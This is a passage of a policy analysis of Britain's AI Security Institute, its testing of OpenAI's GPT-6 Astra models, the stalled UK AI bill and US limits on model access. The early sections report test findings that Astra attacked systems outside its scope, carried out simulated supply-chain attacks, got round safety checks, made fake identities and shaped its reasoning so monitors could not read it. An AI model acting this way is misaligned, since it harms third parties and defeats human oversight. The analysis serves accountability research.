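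The comparison with Sol matters more than the exact rate because OpenAI had told the public that Astra was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI based this claim on its own tests, several of which appear below with AISI's.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had refused an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
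| Kept looking for a way past a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the exercise, in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol in the first three tests and much worse in the fourth. Both sets of results can be right, since a model may respect one kind of boundary and ignore another. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket accepted that Astra had behaved better in OpenAI's tests but warned against assuming that it would respect limits everywhere. AISI's test also has a weakness, because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and might behave differently if it took them to be real.

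Readers of the system card could not see this conflict at launch. The section on AISI's test gave no figure for Sol, and the card's opening seven-point safety overview did not mention the supply-chain attacks. The comparison appeared 25 days after the release. AISI may not have finished it earlier, since it had limited time with the model for at least part of its testing.

OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before launch by making the model harder to jailbreak and adding automated monitoring for harmful behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. Inside the company, it required new alignment tests before staff could use Astra and paused work that did not meet its stricter security rules. But it linked these internal controls to the Hugging Face break-in and to its own tests of Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said those tests meant it could not rule out "critical" cyber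 capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later confirmed that rating after its own investigation, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. There is no public evidence that AISI's supply-chain result caused any of these changes, or delayed or limited the release.

AISI had also raised doubts about how easily anyone could monitor Astra. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematical problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning. Astra could also control the content of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that AISI's testers expected from OpenAI's service were missing. AISI warned that these gaps could undermine monitoring if they continued after release. OpenAI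 published the warning but did not announce a fix with it.

OpenAI's own tests had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company released it anyway, citing alignment tests that showed the new model was more likely to respect restrictions. That decision was defensible. Astra's public version has safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test, and Help Net Security reported that AISI had noted they are designed to block this kind of attack. Because they were off, AISI's result can't show whether they work, though OpenAI has assured the public that they do.

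### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI went much further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the day AISI published its Astra results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

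AISI had found a similar fault in the previous model, and its work may have helped OpenAI decide what to look for, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The reported reason for the decision was OpenAI's own testing. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, linked the decision to the risk that existing safeguards would not contain future models. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about its agents. Days earlier, Australia's prime minister had confirmed that one of them had broken into a government health statistics portal.

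OpenAI released one model despite AISI's evidence that it sometimes attacked targets outside its task, and held back the next, GPT-6.1, after its own tests found a related problem. GPT-6.1 may have behaved much worse than the earlier model. Without GPT-6.1's failure rates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models or gave more weight to its own findings than to AISI's.

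OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. About two weeks later, AISI published a test of the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

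AISI had again switched off the safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond to an attack. A configuration error had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI said the public version had stricter limits and customers needed separate approval to use its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report that drew on the Guardian. The test measured hacking ability, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1.

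The government aimed its practical response at potential victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks and take outdated systems offline. AISI's findings can be used this way without the developer's cooperation, but this leaves British organisations to pay for defences against a risk that an American company helped to create.

### Whether advice is enough

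The best argument for relying on advice is that developers seldom want the faults that AISI finds. A company gains nothing from a safeguard that an attacker can break in ten minutes, but it may lack a skilled outsider who can find the weakness and explain it to the engineers before launch. If the company already wants to repair the fault, a legal order would add little and might take longer. It could also make the company's lawyers more careful about what testers see. On this view, the record on safeguards looks roughly like success, because testers attack each new generation of models and take longer to break the best ones.

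Supporters can also point to the system card. On launch day, OpenAI published AISI's findings that Astra created fake identities and attacked outside software in simulation, along with AISI's warnings about monitoring. No British law required OpenAI to publish the findings, and a company that wanted only a government endorsement would probably have chosen more flattering material.

The counterargument is that a developer free to refuse corrections accepts them voluntarily, and may stop when they become expensive. Most jailbreak repairs cost little compared with a postponed launch. AISI's results on Astra raised the harder question of whether OpenAI should release the model at all, and OpenAI relied on its own tests to decide.

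In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an explanation and AISI later published a critical finding, but no one can trace any consequence to that finding. Bad publicity could count as a consequence, but OpenAI faced so much criticism over its agents in September 2026 that the effect of AISI's test is impossible to isolate.

The reply seems right about accountability, even if the supporters are right that testing makes models safer. It is also hard to judge how often companies refuse, because AISI tends to give developers findings and warnings rather than demands, and a company can leave a warning unanswered without explicitly refusing.

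### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? Yes, in all three cases. It tested Astra before release, but limited time restricted some of the work.
2. Could it publish what it found? Yes, with model names in the two 2026 cases. It pooled its safeguard results, and the comparison between Astra and Sol came out only after launch.
3. Did the company change anything because of it? OpenAI credits the institutes with stronger safeguards. After the July incident it promised to review outside testing, but there is no documented change to Astra that it attributed to AISI's supply-chain result.
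4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? Nothing beyond some bad press. OpenAI bore the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra by its own choice.

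## Investment deals and the delay of Britain's AI law

Developers would have more reason to heed AISI's warnings if ignoring them risked breaking the law. Labour promised a law on frontier models in its 2024 manifesto and won the election that July, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill. In the meantime, ministers signed agreements with several of the companies that such a law would cover, and sought their investment. The government may have given up the law to secure that investment, but the dates also fit other explanations.

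### Two years without a bill

The new British government set out its planned laws in the King's Speech in July 2024. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a March 2026 column in Computer Weekly. This was weaker than the manifesto's promise of binding rules, because ministers committed only to look for a suitable law.

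According to the Computer Weekly column, a draft of the AI law was due at the end of 2024 but never appeared. There was talk of a consultation in late 2025, but none had appeared by March 2026. In December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers backed the campaign group Control AI's call for binding rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied that Britain already regulated AI and that its framework could keep pace, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Yet according to the column, the government itself had said it needed new legislation on frontier AI.

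The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills, according to The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026). None was a dedicated AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Regulating for Growth Bill would create "sandboxes" where businesses can test new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions. The government did not propose duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models.

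By then Keir Starmer was fighting to stay prime minister, and Andy Burnham replaced him in July. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that a plan for compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed in Starmer's last months in office. If so, the government was still considering the idea long after its public promises had stopped.

Before taking office, Burnham suggested that he would drop Starmer's "tech boosterism" and support tougher enforcement (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). His government soon broke up DSIT, and the House of Lords pressed it to explain its strategy and funding for AI (Saran, July 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). In mid-September, the promised bill had still made no progress (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a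 bill to ban superintelligence, which he defined as AI capable of seriously damaging Britain's security, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It said existing regulators had no power to test AI systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

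### Agreements with the same companies

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI and announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He said the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that its work would not change. He also said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

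Anthropic and the government agreed to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Neither mentioned a sum of money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how the company's Claude models could help government agencies. He also said the company would keep working with AISI on testing.

The government's new Sovereign AI unit arranged the agreement with Anthropic, and there is no sign that the company gained any influence over AISI's tests. But the department responsible for testing Anthropic's models now also wanted the company's help with economic growth, and said it would seek similar agreements with other leading developers.

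OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the government, a statement of intent that usually has no legal force. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the memorandum became the basis for Stargate UK, a data-centre project. Google was among the companies that promised to invest in Britain in 2025, and Google DeepMind has a research agreement with AISI.

Most of the promised investment came with the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, another memorandum, which Starmer and Donald Trump signed in September 2025. Kirkwood writes that it covered joint AI research, nuclear energy, quantum technology, and exports of data centres and AI models. The two governments also agreed to align policy, develop AI standards together, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*). The law firm's experts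 said the deal could shape British law for years.

A government that had just promised to align its AI policy with Washington would have found it awkward to impose legal obligations on American developers that the United States did not, even though "pro-innovation" is vague enough that it might still cover a testing law.

*A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that companies now investing in Britain had lobbied against the country's online safety law. It accused the government of ignoring whether American money put Britain's policy independence at risk.

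### Money pledged and money spent

Ministers and companies announced large sums, but it is hard to find out how much anyone has spent.

| Announcement | What was on offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledges alongside the US-UK deal, September 2025 | £31 billion from several companies, mostly for AI infrastructure | Companies abandoned some pledges; total spending is unclear |
| OpenAI's Stargate UK, September 2025 | 8,000 AI chips, rising to 31,000 over time | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |
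| Industrial strategy, figure given in July 2026 | £380 billion of private investment in eight sectors | A minister's claim; it covers much more than AI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic credits, autumn 2026 Budget | Up to £200 million in free or discounted use of models | Too recent to judge |

Some reports treated the £31 billion as the cost of Stargate UK. TechRadar's headline was *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, though the article described the money as wider technology investment. Kirkwood attributes the total to Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others.

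The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced the project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-centre builder Nscale, and had chosen sites in north-east England. Stargate UK should have been well under way by early 2026, but little had happened, according to TechRadar. On 9 April OpenAI paused it and said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted this statement and noted that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing. The regulation was mainly copyright law, which limits what developers can use to train models. Neither OpenAI nor these reports attributed the pause to the promised testing law.

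Kyle, by then business secretary, told MPs in July 2026 that the industrial strategy had "unlocked" the £380 billion, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *The work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2026). The figure could include investment that companies had promised but not made, and some that they would have made anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered the Budget credits, which involve no cash, to a new biosecurity programme that also received £165 million of public money, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). If the programme uses all the credits, their value on paper, £200 million, will exceed the government's contribution. Supplying them probably costs the companies much less, because running a model for one more customer is cheap compared with developing it. The programme may also come to rely on two companies whose models could pose some of the risks it studies.

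### Lindblom's argument

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour that does not depend on a bribe, bargain or threat. He began with the fact that private companies in a market economy decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. Those decisions affect growth, prices and jobs, and voters blame the government when they turn out badly.

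A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't easily order one to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Ministers considering a costly new rule therefore think about the investment it might drive away, and may weaken or drop the rule before any company complains. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business.

Charles Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison* argues that the punishment for upsetting business is automatic. If a new tax makes a planned factory unprofitable, the company may cancel it without wishing to punish anyone, but the jobs are still lost. Ministers learn to avoid such policies.

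Lindblom's argument is hard to test because it predicts that companies will often get their way without leaving evidence of pressure. It can also overstate how often governments defer to business. The political scientist David Vogel objected that American business lost several fights over environmental and consumer protection in the late 1960s and early 1970s. If governments sometimes overrule business, the argument is incomplete unless it explains when they will defer.

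Applied to Britain's AI bill, this theory predicts that ministers would delay duties on developers even without an explicit threat, and would favour measures that help companies invest. They would keep funding AISI, since voluntary tests place little burden on developers. They would defer less to companies if the investment did not arrive or if AI began to cause harm that voters cared about.

The first deadline for a draft passed at the end of 2024, before any of the agreements described above, so those deals can't have caused that delay, but a general desire for growth could have. Much of the record fits that explanation. The February 2025 press release presented the renamed institute as a way to raise confidence in AI and drive its adoption. In the May 2026 King's Speech, the government included the sandboxes and left out the frontier law. Two months later Kyle told MPs that growth "remains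 the priority", and in August the government still wanted to make Britain Europe's leading destination for AI investment, according to IBTimes UK.

Two academics, Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, gave much the same explanation in the New Statesman in June 2025, writing that the government's reluctance to regulate seemed to come from fear of "hobbling a potential cash cow". This was their interpretation, and they did not claim to know any minister's private reasons.

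Other evidence fits Lindblom's argument less well. Britain kept copyright rules that OpenAI had given as a reason to pause Stargate UK. Ministers also had to consider publishers and film companies, which employ people too, and Lindblom's argument gives little guidance when industries want opposite things. Nor did ministers become bolder after the pause, as the King's Speech five weeks later still had no AI bill. They may have hoped that the project would resume or that other companies would invest.

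It is also unclear whether developers opposed a law throughout the delay. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for more government intervention, which should have made it easier for the government to act if it was deferring to them.

### Fear of American retaliation

The US government openly threatened Britain over other laws, mainly the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. The US government also objects to the Online Safety Act, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content.

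According to Kirkwood, the White House warned in February 2025 that it would investigate foreign taxes and regulations it thought discriminated against American companies, and respond with tariffs. ITPro reported that the US-UK technology deal depended on "substantive progress" towards a wider trade agreement, and by December 2025 talks had stalled. They restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood notes that the disputes over the tax and online safety remained unresolved.

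In April 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff", and in June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country planning a digital tax, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In August his administration said the threat was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider its tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). According to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites, British officials were willing to discuss the tax but wanted to keep it until a global arrangement could replace it.

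These threats gave ministers good reason to worry about a new law that would mainly affect American developers. In July 2026, Kyle told MPs that America's technology giants strengthened its position in negotiations, and asked them to imagine how much a British Nvidia would help him in trade talks.

But Kirkwood lists disputes over farm products, online safety and digital taxes, not the AI bill. The first missed deadline also came before Trump returned to office in January 2025, although ministers already knew he had won the election. The threat of retaliation is a stronger explanation for the delay in 2025 and 2026, when the government was negotiating with Washington and had signed up to closer alignment on AI policy. Even then, the link to the AI bill is an inference from the timing and from threats over other laws.

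Britain also did not concede everything. Starmer's government considered cutting the Digital Services Tax in return for lower tariffs, but kept the tax. One possible reason is that abolishing it would reduce government revenue, whereas postponing an AI bill costs the Treasury nothing.

### Lack of parliamentary time

Parliament can pass only a limited number of laws in a session, and a bill on frontier models would be technically difficult to draft. It could also have reopened the argument over copyright, which a minister might well have wanted to avoid. According to Mondaq, that argument had dominated the final stages of the Data (Use and Access) Bill as it went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords.

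This explains some of the delay, but probably not all of it. The government had almost two years between its first and second King's Speeches, and it could have published a draft bill or held a consultation without using any time in Parliament. It then left the AI bill out of the 37 bills it chose for the new session.

The explanation fits Starmer's last months better. On the day of the May speech, many Labour MPs were trying to force him out, and The Week reported that Buckingham Palace had privately asked whether the ceremony should go ahead. A prime minister in that position could easily let a testing plan lapse without deciding against it. Burnham then had to reorganise the department that would have written the bill. The timing supports this account, but the Guardian's report is also consistent with ministers quietly dropping a plan they expected companies or Washington to dislike.

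### Belief in voluntary testing

Ministers may simply have thought the voluntary system worked. AISI was getting more models than in its first months, and the government probably would not have promised it another £120 million if it thought AISI's tests were useless. IBTimes UK reported that in August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said he cared more about effective safety outcomes than about any particular way of achieving them. DSIT had made a similar case in December 2025 when it defended the existing framework.

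Narayan gave a stranger reason at Labour's conference that autumn. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan had overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but this does not amount to a ban.

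Even if Narayan were right, his argument would have little bearing on AISI's problem. OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models mainly in the United States and sell them in Britain. A ban on building frontier models in Britain would not give AISI access to a model built in California, or make the developer fix what AISI found.

The government's record also counts against this explanation. Labour said in 2024 that it wanted binding rules, later acknowledged that frontier AI needed legislation, and apparently considered compulsory testing in 2026. Ministers could have changed their minds as AISI's access improved, but they have not published an assessment comparing voluntary testing with a legal duty. Burnham may have preferred an international solution. The Straits Times reported that by 30 November he was seeking a G20 agreement on AI, while admitting that the world could not wait for the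 leaders' summit a year later.

Belief and economic interest are also difficult to separate, because a minister who needs investment has a reason to believe that voluntary testing is enough, and may do so sincerely. Lindblom's argument therefore seems the best explanation for the early delay and for the choice of bills in May 2026, with American pressure making a law less attractive from 2025 onwards. That judgement rests on the pattern of decisions, since no minister has publicly said that the government held back the bill for investment or to please Washington. Cabinet papers might settle the question, but governments normally keep them closed for 20 years.

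### Moves between government and developers

Companies can also gain influence through the people they hire. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, whom the Guardian called the architect of Britain's AI strategy, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chair of ARIA, the government agency that funds high-risk scientific research. The government reportedly let him keep both jobs at first. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned the company, but he resigned from the agency within days.

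On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the new business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. In the letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (Business and Trade Committee, 2026), he asked when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what safeguards the department had agreed with Anthropic, and how it had assessed the conflict of interest. He also asked whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, whether the government would publish their advice, and whether it would review the rules on moves to technology companies. He wanted an answer within four days, and complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

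Clifford's move does not explain why the AI bill stalled. The letter contains no evidence that he delayed it or helped Anthropic while in government, and ARIA does not test frontier models. But his knowledge of how ministers and officials think about AI would be valuable to any company that lobbies them. According to Kirkwood, critics had already accused Starmer's government of giving too much weight to large technology companies' views in policy consultations.

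Hiring from AI developers has helped AISI, but those developers may also offer its staff their next jobs. That prospect could make officials reluctant to offend a developer, though there is no public evidence that it has made an AISI test more lenient. Requiring a long gap between leaving AISI and joining a developer would reduce the risk, but it could also make specialists less willing to join the institute.

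### The four questions

1. Did the institute get the model? Sometimes, but none of these deals is known to have given AISI a legal right to test one. Anthropic promised to keep working with it.
2. Could it publish what it found? The announced terms of the Anthropic agreement placed no new limits on AISI's reports, and gave it no new right to publish them.
3. Did the company change anything because of it? The deals brought promises of investment and model credits, but no documented change to a model's safety.
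4. Did refusal or inaction cost the company anything? No. The law that might have imposed a cost had not appeared by September 2026, and OpenAI paused its data-centre project without any known penalty.

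## How the US government cut and restored British access in 2026

British ministers had reason to fear that Washington would punish Britain for a new AI law. In 2026 they found that the US government could also interrupt AISI's access to models, and might do so even if Britain passed no law. It gave Anthropic an order in June and, according to unnamed officials, made a request to Anthropic and OpenAI in September. A company can be prosecuted for defying an order but can legally refuse a request, though it may still have reasons to comply.

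### The June export order

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) put the testing period at 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US government would see a model before any other outside partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified.

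A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to selected organisations, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had both models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

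At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

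Lutnick's letter was clearly an order. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

Lutnick's legal basis was export control, the system under which American companies need a licence to send certain goods and technology abroad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, he cited a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. That power applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

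The department had never used these powers in this way or treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Customers also use Anthropic's models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the existing controls did not cover it. A regulation aimed at countries such as China and Russia was also an odd basis for a ban that covered Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

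Lutnick gave Anthropic no detailed reason. Anthropic believed that the government had heard about a jailbreak for Fable 5, and said the technique had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that another company had reported the jailbreak. It also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

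The order made no exception for close allies, as Key pointed out in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, so its terms covered AISI's staff. The order probably did little harm to AISI's work, because the institute had tested both models before their release. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days.

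On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House. On 30 June, after a review, he lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By late July AISI was using Mythos 5 in the cyber exercise that got out of control.

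To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government obtained these changes in less than three weeks, although Anthropic disputed that much needed fixing. Nobody has traced a comparable change to AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra.

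### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It added that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners, including international ones.

Just over a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. This seems to have been a first for Anthropic, but Google had withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro from AISI until after its release in 2025. The newspaper was therefore wrong to claim that this had never happened before with a major model, a claim repeated in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

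AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in his letter to the MP Liam Byrne that the institute, like every other organisation outside the United States, had lacked access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, and de Zoete wrote that AISI had tested it before its release. Some American developers were therefore still sharing new models with Britain.

Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 are much less clear. Lutnick had lifted the June restrictions two months earlier, and nobody has published an order covering the new model. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic was legally free to give it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that British officials thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration. That is plausible given the June restrictions, and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government also suggests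 it. But the company has not explained its decision, and "coordinating" could mean anything from following instructions to keeping officials informed.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get the new Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the request to cover these models. If so, AISI could presumably use the released versions like any other customer, but it would have missed the chance to report faults before launch.

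The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Almost nothing was said on the record. According to Stan, both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not answer questions from either news organisation.

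Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models. Politico and Reuters described a request, and none of these accounts mentions a legal power or penalty behind it. The closest thing to a legal basis is the executive order of 2 June, which was itself voluntary.

Still, the two companies had good reasons to comply. RUSI had warned after the June order that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and Anthropic had just experienced this. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American firm to be given that label. The company was also preparing to list on the stock market. OpenAI had already accepted one such request in June, when it initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Good relations with Washington can also bring a developer government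 contracts.

The senior official told Politico that prior American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's case, unless the US government finished reviewing that model early enough for AISI to test it before launch. It is also possible that officials applied the policy unevenly, or described it as more settled than it was.

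### What Britain got back in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times published a Reuters summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

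Narayan's speech confirmed that AISI had Argon, a new Google model, but not that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in Politico's report, had resumed sharing theirs. He did not name all the models that AISI was testing, according to The Indian Express. According to Butcher, however, The Telegraph reported that the reversal covered all three developers.

In early December, OpenAI said that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. There is no similar public confirmation for a new Anthropic model, and no sign that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

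The British government says it regained access through talks. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan described weeks of discussions with the US government and developers, including at a gathering hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. Neither account explains why the US government restored access or whether Britain offered anything in return. The US government may have restored it only because its tests were finished.

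Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", and he did not claim to have secured lasting access. The agreements with developers were still voluntary, and no published commitment prevents the White House from making the same request again.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal force | Confirmed on the record | Still unclear or from unnamed sources |
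|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order with civil and criminal penalties | Anthropic's statement confirmed the order | The government's reasons |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations | No known order | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter | Whether Washington asked for this |
| 24 September | Politico reported the White House request | Request | No confirmation from the White House or either company | The request, its origin and its purpose |
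| 11–12 October | Telegraph reported a reversal; Narayan said AISI was testing new models | Reported withdrawal of the request | AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon | Which developers the reversal covered, and for how long |

### A second veto

The June order is the clearest evidence that a developer's willingness to cooperate is not enough. Anthropic had just worked with AISI on Fable 5. It publicly disagreed with the order but still had to cut off foreign users. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

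In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described AISI's access as a form of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials now suspected, on the US government. AISI's expertise and credibility give a developer reasons to share a model, but they don't help if the developer's home government forbids sharing it.

A home government's influence also makes refusals harder to judge. If a company withholds a model without explaining why, an outsider can't tell whether the company was unwilling, under pressure or bound by an order. Anthropic may have wanted to give Mythos 5.1 to AISI and felt unable to, or it may have found the US government's attitude convenient. Britain would need to know which before it could fairly hold the company responsible.

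This should not have surprised the British government. Jade Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis had predicted that states would use export controls on technology companies for national security reasons, and Key identified her as the prime minister's AI adviser at the time of the June order.

### The American case for testing first

Mythos-class models can reportedly find previously unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A government that learns such a model is coming has good reason to protect its own systems before more people can use it. The senior official gave Politico essentially this explanation. Britain would probably want a similar head start if a British company had built the model.

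Sharing a model also creates more opportunities to steal or misuse it. Mayer Brown questioned the reach of the June order but accepted that public evidence supported concern about foreign military intelligence services. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that developers' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. His warning supports the American concern about theft, but it was about the developers' defences, not AISI's.

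Washington may also have a political motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web noted that, from that perspective, a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious".

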